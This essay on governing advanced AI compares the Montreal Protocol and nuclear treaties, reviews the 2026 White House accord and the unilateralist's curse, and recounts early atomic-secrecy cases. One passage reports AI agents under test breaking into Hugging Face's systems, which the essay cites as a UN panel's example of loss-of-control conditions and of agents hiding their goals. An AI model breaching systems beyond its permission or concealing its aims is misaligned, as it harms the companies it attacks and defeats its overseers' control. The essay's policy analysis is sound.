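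The Montreal Protocol first required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As evidence and substitutes improved, governments tightened it, and rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996. Poorer countries had an extra ten years and a fund to help pay for the change. Members report what they produce and trade. They may not trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out lost customers and suppliers. Every member of the United Nations has now joined.

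Countries have phased out about 99% of the controlled substances, and scientists advising the UN expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. Atmospheric measurements can also reveal violations. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, Chinese authorities cracked down, and the emissions fell.

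Ozone depletion was an unusually easy problem for nations to solve together. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer. If the United States had acted alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. Few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements.

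### How AI compares

These cases suggest four conditions that make agreement easier, but four famous cases are weak evidence. The conditions also don't guarantee agreement. The Baruch Plan failed even though everyone knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima and only one country had it.

| Case | Visible harm | Few producers | Cheap substitute | Workable checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Yes | Yes | No | Proposed but never tried |
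| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | Yes | Partly, through alliances | Yes, with gaps |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Little | No | Yes, for countries with nuclear weapons | No |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI in December 2026 | Some | For now | No | Possible for large training runs |

AI has begun to do visible harm. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes this as a case where three conditions for losing control occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control. It sees the immediate lesson as a failure of basic security, but worries more about training methods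 that can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they are doing.

People who already disagree about AI can each read the incident as support for their own view, which they could not do with a satellite picture of the ozone hole. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel says governments need evidence to make good rules but may run out of time if they wait for it to become conclusive.

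There are still few producers. Six companies signed the White House accord, and a handful of Chinese developers compete with them. Nearly all of them need very large numbers of advanced chips, which few factories can make. But as training methods improve, each year more developers will be able to reach any given level of ability.

The largest obstacle may be that more capable AI has no substitute. DuPont could give up one chemical and sell another, but a company asked to stop building more capable AI has nothing comparable to sell. Basu reports that Anthropic's share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Governments have similar incentives, because they expect AI to bring military and economic power.

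Inspectors could probably find a large AI training run, because it needs a big data centre and a lot of electricity. Research on better training methods is harder to detect because, as with biology, people can do it in an ordinary building on equipment that has many innocent uses.

### What governments have agreed about AI

The international summits on AI began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Later summits in Seoul and Paris gave more attention to innovation and economic opportunity, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025.

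A year later, in New Delhi, the United States joined more than 80 countries in signing a declaration, along with China, Russia and Iran. According to MeriTalk, the declaration is non-binding and has seven "pillars". One is secure and trusted AI, and the others include economic growth, science and efficient systems. Governments that are enemies on most other matters all signed it, probably because it requires none of them to stop anything.

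The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve as individuals. The panel's findings don't need UN approval, which protects its independence. But its reports may not prescribe policies, and they cover only non-military AI, so they leave out the uses that frighten governments most. The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July.

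The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, written by a former negotiator for 134 developing countries, argues that the panel needs both scientific credibility and political legitimacy. It cites climate and biodiversity as evidence that shared science can spur collective action. Shared science did help with ozone, but decades of excellent climate reports have not stopped emissions from rising. Countries seem more likely to act on shared evidence when doing so is cheap.

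The forum, called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, met for the first time in Geneva in July. According to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), governments, companies, academics and civil society had two days to discuss how to regulate AI. A meeting like this gives many countries a voice that MIRI's two-member council would not, but it has no power to make rules.

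China and the United States disagree about whether a world body should have power over AI. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. That September Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the UN that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. But the Chinese proposal put a lot of emphasis on spreading the technology, so China's support for an organisation does not imply support for a halt.

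The two governments have made more progress with each other. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for dealing with incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two governments will also speed up work on military crisis communications. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

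In November, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the new promise will work. An inspector would have trouble telling whether an officer had made a decision or just approved a machine's recommendation.

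People have compared the incident channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The comparison is fairly encouraging, because although the hotline controlled no weapons, the two governments agreed to ban most nuclear tests within two months and finished the Non-Proliferation Treaty five years later. But they had also just come close to nuclear war, which made them take the danger seriously in a way that the Hugging Face incident has not.

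### The accord signed at the White House

The main American response to this year's incidents is the accord of 29 September 2026. Mascellino describes its four layers of control. In early December, the companies and a government task force agreed on dates for these layers, which Stan (2026) gives in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer | Who does the work | Date |
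|---|---|---|
| Controls on what models can do, including hacking and biological or chemical threats | The company | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | A team inside the company | Team in place by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent assessment | An outside auditor that the company hires | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing |
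| Oversight of everyone above | An independent committee of the company's board | The company aims to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

An outside auditor is better than a company checking itself, and a board committee that hears directly from the auditor will find it harder to claim ignorance. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor and sets its own minimum standards. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). That change would help a great deal, because officials could then compare the companies and notice if one was hiding a problem.

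Nobody is responsible for punishing a company that breaks the safety accord between the White House and major AI developers, which Trump called "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies that deceive their customers and so might have been able to act on a false safety promise.

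Other laws allow some punishment. A group of lawyers has brought a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under California's computer fraud law. California also requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In September it became the first state to pass a law on standards for AI audits. A $1 million penalty is tiny for a company hoping to be worth $2 trillion, though the publicity might hurt more.

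The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for this power. It applies to models that companies put on the European market, so it gives the EU much less control over a dangerous model that a company keeps for its own use.

David Sacks, who advises Trump, argues that the law would punish companies that neglected the dangers. Safety advocates reply that such laws apply only after the damage is done. Sacks has a point about ordinary harms, because the prospect of a lawsuit makes companies careful in advance, but that prospect does little to prevent extinction, since no one would be left to sue.

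The Biden administration obtained voluntary promises from seven AI companies in July 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second group. That October, Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs to the government, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress could make such duties harder to undo by passing a law, but Duball describes Congress as at an impasse, and the Speaker of the House said that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of the House's own earlier task force.

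The accord says its measures might eventually become law, and Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, both called it a start. It could become one, because auditors who spend 2027 learning to test these companies would be useful to any government that later wanted inspectors.

### Conditions that governments can change

Soares was right that no worldwide effort existed to control AI, and none exists in December 2026. No international body can order a company to stop training a model. But governments have improved conditions that had looked fixed, so the lack of such an effort doesn't show that they are incapable of control. CFC makers put much more effort into substitutes once they expected regulation. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban made it expensive for countries to stay out, and nuclear inspectors gained wider powers after Iraq fooled them.

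The few countries that dominate the production of AI chips could sell them only to buyers who accept inspection, much as the nuclear powers offered reactors to countries that renounced nuclear weapons. This would probably work for a limited number of years, because the countries left out would try to make their own chips. It would also need China's agreement, or it would become another way to compete with China.

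Time is the more serious difficulty. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper and the Montreal Protocol, and 23 between Hiroshima and the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that the Biological Weapons Convention came much faster, but that was partly because governments left out inspections. To agree quickly on an AI treaty that could be verified, governments would need inspection methods ready before negotiations began. They could start developing those methods now, while they still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

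## How well-meaning groups go wrong when each decides alone

Until governments reach an agreement, every company or state that could take a drastic step has to decide for itself whether to take it. This is dangerous even if all of them are careful and want only what is best for everyone. The more of them there are, the more likely it is that one will badly misjudge the step and take it, and one is enough to cause the harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

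One example is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have brought them there before 1859, when a grazier called Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two. He reportedly thought they "could do little harm" and would give him something to hunt. The rabbits went on to ruin large areas of farmland, and the fact that everyone else had chosen not to import them did nothing to prevent it.

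### The model

Suppose N parties could each take a step whose true value to the world is V. If V is negative, the step does more harm than good. Nobody knows V, so each party makes its own estimate, which equals V plus a random error. The errors are independent, and each party acts if its estimate is above zero.

When V is negative, a party goes wrong only if its error is larger than −V. Let F(x) be the chance that an error is no larger than x. Each party then correctly holds back with probability F(−V), and all N hold back with probability F(−V)^N. The chance that at least one wrongly acts is

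1 − F(−V)^N

If V = −1 and errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the harm is about as large as a typical error. F(1) is about 0.841, so a single party would wrongly take the step about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one party does so is 50% with four parties, 58% with five, and 97% with twenty.

The parties in the larger groups are no greedier, and no worse at judging, than the single party. Their errors are as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful, but only the most hopeful estimate affects what happens. Auctions have a similar problem, called the "winner's curse": the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

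### Votes and vetoes

Now suppose the five parties agree to act only if enough of them are in favour. The same arithmetic gives the chance of each kind of mistake.

| Parties that must favour the step | Chance of taking a bad step (V = −1) | Chance of missing a good step (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 58% | 0.01% |
| Any two | 18% | 0.3% |
| Three (a majority) | 3% | 3% |
| Four | 0.3% | 18% |
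| All five | 0.01% | 58% |

A majority vote does best if taking a bad step and blocking a good one are equally bad. If all five parties must agree, they block a good step as often as they would take a bad one if each could act alone. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Their examples include treaties that every signatory must ratify and the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

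The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and several still have not. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) points out that states usually need everyone's signature to form an agreement, but any one of them may withdraw once it is in force.

The model is as much an argument against single vetoes as against acting alone. People who cite the unilateralist's curse against a laboratory's secret plan should also worry about MIRI's draft treaty, under which either the United States or China could block a surprise inspection. In the model, two parties who must both agree miss a good step 29% of the time and take a bad one 2.5% of the time. That trade-off seems fair for deciding whether to lift a ban on superintelligence, because the two governments could correct a mistaken refusal at the next vote. But it is a bad one for deciding whether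 to inspect a suspected secret data centre, because the delay could be disastrous.

Other research on voting complicates the case against vetoes. In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) let laboratory groups choose their own voting rules to test an older theory that requiring more agreement reduces the harm a decision does to people who opposed it. The account of the curse leaves out that harm because it assumes that everyone wants the same thing. *A rationale for unanimity in committees* acknowledges that unanimity is generally a poor way to pool information, but finds that it can work well when members gain or lose personally by how they vote. Majority rule lets them leave the hard vote to someone else, but unanimity makes them all equally responsible. Government delegates with voters at home have roughly this kind of personal stake.

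### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" as the general remedy. Someone acting for the common good who could take or spoil a step alone should become less likely to do so, by enough to remove the bias if everyone in that position did the same. They describe three ways to follow the principle.

**Deliberation.** The parties can share their evidence and reasoning. If the five in the example averaged their estimates, they would take the bad step only about 1.3% of the time, less often than with a majority vote. But some information is dangerous to share, and people often disagree even after seeing the same evidence. Talking also takes time. The economist Krista Saral notes that groups that can talk freely reach a consensus whatever the voting rule, but that when talking is burdensome they stop as soon as they have enough votes. The voting rule therefore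 matters most to people in a hurry, as anyone considering a pivotal act would be.

A party's decision makes a difference only if nobody else acts, so each party should judge the step's value as if its own estimate were the highest. In the paper's example, the step's true value, V, is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If only one party could act, it should do so on any estimate above 0. If two could, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, only on one above about 1. With that threshold, a group of four would take a step worth −1 about 9% of the time, compared with 50% if each acted on any estimate above 0, but it would also miss a step worth +1 about 6% of the time.

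*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse in its usual form applies only to parties who fail to consider what the others' choices imply. For example, fifteen scientists might each be able to publish the same risky paper, which is equally likely to be useful or harmful, and their impressions of it might be right 75% of the time. If they all followed their impressions, at least one would publish a harmful paper almost 99% of the time. A scientist who likes the paper might notice that her choice matters only if the other fourteen have stayed silent, infer that they all think it harmful, and stay silent too. But if everyone reasons like that, she can infer nothing from their silence and has to rely on her own judgement.

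In the stable solution, each scientist with a favourable impression publishes only about 15% of the time. The group then publishes a harmful paper about 43% of the time and fails to publish a useful one about 18% of the time. A majority vote would make each mistake less than 2% of the time, so even perfectly rational altruists should prefer to vote.

The parties can also defer, keeping their own opinions but letting someone else decide. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest person decides for everyone would cut the chance of taking the bad step to 16%, however many parties there were. More sensible rules are to follow existing laws and institutions, to hold a majority vote or, if the parties cannot contact each other, to imagine how a vote would go. The biologists who paused their DNA experiments in 1974 were setting up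 a joint decision of this kind.

If only the parties able to act can vote, two out of three could approve a step that millions of affected people oppose. Such a vote also favours enthusiasts, since it leaves out anyone who could have developed the ability to act but chose not to because the step looked like a bad idea.

An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), also discusses the risk of strengthening groups that are already powerful. For example, a cartel of mafia bosses does less damage if each boss is quick to leave. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the people with access to them. An employee who wanted to reveal that an AI company had hidden a dangerous test result might similarly lose a vote among colleagues, so the people at risk from the system would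 need a vote too.

### What the experiments found

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments on the unilateralist's curse with 1,518 people, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and judges. Members of each group shared a goal but had different information. People often acted when their own information made the step look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more, so they usually acted too often. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which made the problem less common when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

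In *Unilateralist*, Baldava rebuilt one of the games as a computer model. A prize is in box A or box B, and the group opens A unless at least one member insists on B. Each member gets a private hint that is between 51% and 100% reliable, and decides beforehand how reliable a hint must be before they will act on it. In Baldava's approximation of the results, people in groups of three demand about 76% reliability, which is almost exactly right. People in groups of forty demand 77% when they should demand 96%. Raising the prize from one cent to a dollar increases the reliability people demand by about four percentage points.

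People seem to be about equally cautious whatever the size of their group, and that level of caution happens to suit groups of about three. In a group of six, the number of companies that signed the White House accord, the right threshold in this game is already about 85%. People's dislike of being solely responsible might help in a decision about AI, but it depends on someone surviving to blame them. A group that expects everyone to die unless it acts may be more afraid of being blamed for holding back than for acting.

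Experiments on auctions suggest that people find it hard to discount their own estimates. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports average bids from a 1994 experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman. In one version, failing to consider what winning would reveal about the item should lead people to bid too much, and participants bid 3.78 when the theoretical bid was about 3. In another, the same oversight should lead people to bid too little, and participants bid 0.74 instead of about 1. Where the oversight made no difference, they bid 2.03, almost exactly the theoretical bid of 2.

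Practice may help people decide more rationally. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites research on federal auctions in which firms' bids were impressively rational. But firms can bid many times and find out what they won, and nobody gets that kind of practice at decisions that could end the world.

Nobody seems to have tested the unilateralist's curse in the field. People often cite as an example the scientists who synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published their work. One of them told KPBS (2018) that "someone had to bite the bullet and do this". Gregory Lewis asked whether this was a case of the curse in *Horsepox synthesis* (2018). It looks like one, but a single case cannot confirm the model, particularly when nobody knows whether the publication will do more harm than good.

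### When the assumptions fail

AI developers read the same papers and hire from the same small pool of researchers, so their errors are not independent. If half of the variance in five parties' errors comes from a shared source, the chance that at least one of them takes the step worth −1 falls from 58% to about 41%, because they are more often right or wrong together. But the chance that a majority vote goes wrong rises from 3% to about 11%. Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also make majority voting, the best remedy for it, less reliable. This is a good reason to include people from outside the field in any vote.

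The developers do not entirely share aims either, since each would like to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes most of the prize while everyone bears the risk. It finds a "suicide region" where competitors rush to deploy a technology even though they expect a net loss. Being more modest about their estimates would not help, because they already know the race is likely to hurt them. In this model, even a frightening accident would not stop them unless it changed what they stood to gain or lose. Some of the danger from AI companies is of this kind, and a law with real penalties would reduce it more than an appeal to humility.

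The model also assumes that a step is worth the same whoever takes it. Developers who see themselves as custodians instead believe that powerful AI is dangerous in other hands and safer in theirs. They could be right, but *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, which applies the model to campaigns on behalf of AI systems that might have feelings, warns that people overrate their own ideas. It adds that parties that make more mistakes are more likely both to act when they should not and to carry out the step badly.

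The calculation also covers only a single decision, and real parties can change their minds. If others can undo a bad step, the curse is milder. If nobody can, each reconsideration adds risk, because a party that held back before may now act, and that act is final. Five parties that reconsider once a year would have twenty chances to make a mistake in four years. If their errors were independent each time, the probability of at least one mistake would again be 97%. That figure is too high, because their errors would really be similar from year to year.

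In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Stuart Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics but thinks that society often has the problem under control, because institutions can catch individual mistakes. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials will test for them. Entrepreneurs can pursue ideas that most people think worthless, because the bad ones will fail in the market. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, for areas with weak regulation and for new technologies. He named future AI as an example of all three.

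AI in 2026 still fits that description fairly well. The accord has no penalties, and if companies deferred to their own governments, the same problem would arise among governments. If twenty governments each set their own rules, whatever the most optimistic one allows can be built somewhere.

### The case for lone dissenters

Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might have done harm if people had always followed it, since much of what people now call progress began with someone who defied nearly everybody. In the 2013 version, they admitted that the principle seemed to tell Galileo to obey the Church, which they called embarrassing. They suggest that people in the past may have been so deferential that the curse was a useful corrective. Freitas-Groff, in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, wonders whether that is still true. If so, a deliberate principle of conformity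 would make people too timid.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* accepts that the curse is real. But it argues that lawsuits, lost funding and the wish to fit in already discourage dissenters, so people who oppose a step should argue from its specific harms instead of from a general rule. It cites Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman as heroes.

Schindler, Tubman, Semmelweis and Petrov are poor examples of what the model describes, because none of them took an irreversible step that affected the whole world while well-meaning and equally informed people objected. Schindler and Tubman were rescuing people from the Nazis and from slaveholders, who did not share their aims. Semmelweis made doctors wash their hands, which they could have quickly stopped doing if it had failed. Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles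 was a false alarm. His decision was closer to a veto on something irreversible, and it is a good argument for letting a single person stop a launch. The historical record also cannot include a lone act that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to record it.

The essay is more persuasive about ideas. A group's members need to think for themselves, or their votes contain little information. One commenter advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". Some lone acts are also helpful. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), the flipside of the curse is that if one state finds a way to handle alignment and shares it, others will probably adopt it. Unlike stopping other people's work by force, publishing a safety method usually leaves them free to ignore it.

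### A group that thinks only it can act

A group at Soares's ground zero might reply that the curse does not apply to it, because no one else can act and N is 1. If so, its chance of wrongly taking a step worth −1 is 16%, and it has no reason to discount its estimate to account for other actors. It would also be wrong to hold back automatically, since it would then miss every good step.

When only one group is able to act, that is seldom an accident. Others may have been able to develop the same power and decided that it was a bad idea. If three leading laboratories have all rejected pivotal acts, as Critch believed, a fourth that built the means to carry one out would be the only one able to act, but also the most optimistic of the four. It should use the threshold for acting that applies to four parties, because the other three made their decisions years earlier by not building those means.

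The group may also be only the first of several to gain the ability to act. If others will have it in two years, the party that acts now is probably the one that most underrates the value of waiting. Waiting could still be a mistake if one of the others is about to cause a catastrophe, but then the group should be able to name that party and explain why it expects the catastrophe.

Even a group that is the only one able to act can consult people who cannot. If it asked five independent judges, each as accurate as itself, and followed the majority, its chance of taking the bad step would fall from 16% to 3%. Its own staff would not be independent enough for this, since many of them joined because they believed in the plan.

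The judges' answers would be most informative in the emergency such a group imagines. If the step were worth +3, each judge would favour it more than 99% of the time. So if most of the judges oppose it, the step is probably less valuable than the group thinks, unless the group knows something important that the judges do not.

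## Small groups that have made such decisions before

Scientists have several times known about a danger that almost nobody else had heard of. For five of these cases, three involving the atomic bomb and two involving biology, there are fairly good records of whom the scientists consulted and what happened as a result.

### Szilard and the secret of fission

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, as it then was, and suspected that he wanted the patent to make money. In *Scientists with a secret*,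 the historian Spencer Weart used private papers and interviews to reconstruct what happened next.

In January 1939 Szilard, who had no job or home, learned in New York that German chemists had split the uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to cause more splits, a bomb might be possible. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret, and Fermi answered, "Nuts!" But when Szilard and Edward Teller pressed for secrecy in March, Fermi agreed to abide by the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers.

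Szilard had no authority over anyone, so he and a few friends had to recruit the other laboratories by letter and telegram. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a rival group in Washington agreed to hold back its papers, and the journal's editor joined in. Niels Bohr also went along, though he doubted that secrecy would work. Under the plan, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would still have exchanged results privately.

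Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused to join the pact. Szilard had written to him in February, promising a cable if the matter became serious, but no cable came for weeks and the French assumed he had dropped the idea. They believed in open science and expected power stations long before bombs. They also feared losing credit and funding to anyone who published first, and strongly doubted that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees. A mistaken press release had also led them to think that Americans had already published the main result. In April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released, which prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. Joliot-Curie could end the pact alone, much as the unilateralist's curse would predict, but rivalry and confusion contributed as much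 as his judgement of the danger.

A year later Szilard tried again. The American government had set up a uranium committee, but it left secrecy to the physicists. Szilard withheld a paper of his own and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a doctoral thesis. He also suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications they needed for their careers. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor, but a senior colleague persuaded him to withhold it. German scientists later measured carbon wrongly and abandoned it.

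In June 1940, with France collapsing, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors as a member of a National Research Council committee. He proposed that they send papers on fission to a group of physicists, who would publish the harmless ones and circulate the others privately. Authors whose papers were withheld would get credit later, with the original date. The editors agreed, and within weeks the physicists were censoring all American fission research without government involvement.

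Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. MIRI's *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015) is more cautious, judging that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project but may have made little difference, because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. The silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

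The physicists had agreed only to keep dangerous knowledge from certain governments. Once their own government wanted a weapon, they kept that knowledge for its use, and the results they had withheld helped them build the weapon.

### Whether the bomb would ignite the air

The leaders of the Manhattan Project had to decide whether their bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller had raised the possibility at the Berkeley meeting in 1942. Robert Oppenheimer took it seriously enough to travel by train to Michigan, where Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, was on holiday. Compton recalled that both men thought more experiments were needed, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). But when the first bomb exploded in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the assurance that the atmosphere would not ignite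 rested on theory.

A paper by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller is dated August 1946, after the test, though people often cite it as the calculation that cleared the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report in 1943, but the historian Alex Wellerstein, who discusses the episode on his blog Restricted Data, has seen only a reference to it.

The 1946 paper compares the energy that burning air would produce with the energy it would lose as radiation. The losses are always larger, even on assumptions that exaggerate the danger. At the most extreme temperatures, the losses are only about 1.6 times the gains, but no bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to those temperatures. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still noted the "absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" and called for more work. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee measured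 the reactions and found them less likely than the paper had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the measurements mattered.

The best-known part of the story, and the least certain, is an account the novelist Pearl Buck gave in a Sunday magazine in 1959. She wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage and Hans Bethe's reply that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

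The 1946 paper contains no probability. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced one. Kent nevertheless infers that Compton gave Buck the figure, because Compton seems never to have corrected it. The Nautilus article *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* questions how much of the interview took place, because many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Compton may well have mentioned the number in old age, but there is no good evidence that anyone used it as a threshold during the war.

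The figure has also changed in the retelling. Horgan (2015), in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives it as one in three million, about nine times smaller. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* repeats the smaller figure in reporting a proposal by the physicist Max Tegmark and three students. They want developers to calculate, before releasing an advanced AI, the chance that it would escape human control. The proposal is sensible, but the precedent is poor because Bethe could show that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it, and nobody has an equation like that for AI.

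Even a real threshold would have raised the question of who was entitled to set it. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. A wartime leader might have accepted that, since the war was killing more people than that every day, but there is little sign that anyone asked one. According to a reader's comment on Restricted Data, Daniel Ellsberg found no record of the scientists raising the matter with civilian authorities. At least one senior official, James Conant, did know of the risk. He helped oversee the project for President Roosevelt, and at the test he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

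In 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman worried that an underwater nuclear test might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but wrote that the case for running "even the slightest risk" of such a catastrophe looked exceedingly weak to an outsider. He mostly feared that the public would turn against science if it learned that the safety argument was flimsy. Colleagues forwarded his views to General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, but Wellerstein could not establish whether they changed anything. According to Time, Bethe reassured a Senate committee about ignition, but only after the bomb had become public.

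### What Congress knew

The project had some democratic authority. Roosevelt, an elected president, had approved it, and Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* lists the vice-president and the secretary of war as members of its top policy group in December 1941. Most of Congress funded it without knowing what it was. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the reporter Catie Edmondson, describes how congressional leaders slipped $800 million into a 1944 spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight legislators knew what the money was for.

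In February 1945 Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, reported in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that there was "growing restlessness" in Congress about a project that employed 120,000 people and had already cost $1.2 billion. Albert Engel, a Republican on the appropriations committee, threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project himself. He recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being.

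The War Department had also refused to let a Senate committee led by Harry Truman visit one of the plants. Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945, and he then had to approve a visit by Engel and a few other congressmen.

The need to keep the bomb secret from Germany was a good reason not to debate it in public. It was a much weaker reason for limiting legislators to questions about the cost of roads, since a small committee could have heard the rest in private. That committee might well have let the test go ahead, which would have been reasonable given the physics. But someone outside the project would have had a chance to ask what the scientists had not measured.

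### The Franck Report

By spring 1945 Germany was beaten, and some of the project's scientists wanted a say in what happened next. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Nazi Germany, had joined the project on the condition that he could put his views on the bomb's use to someone at the highest level. In June he chaired a committee of seven, including Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg, at Compton's Chicago laboratory.

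The Franck Report described the scientists who wrote it as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which the rest of mankind was unaware. They did not claim authority over policy. They argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly on atomic weapons for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust that international control would need. They recommended demonstrating the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from many countries.

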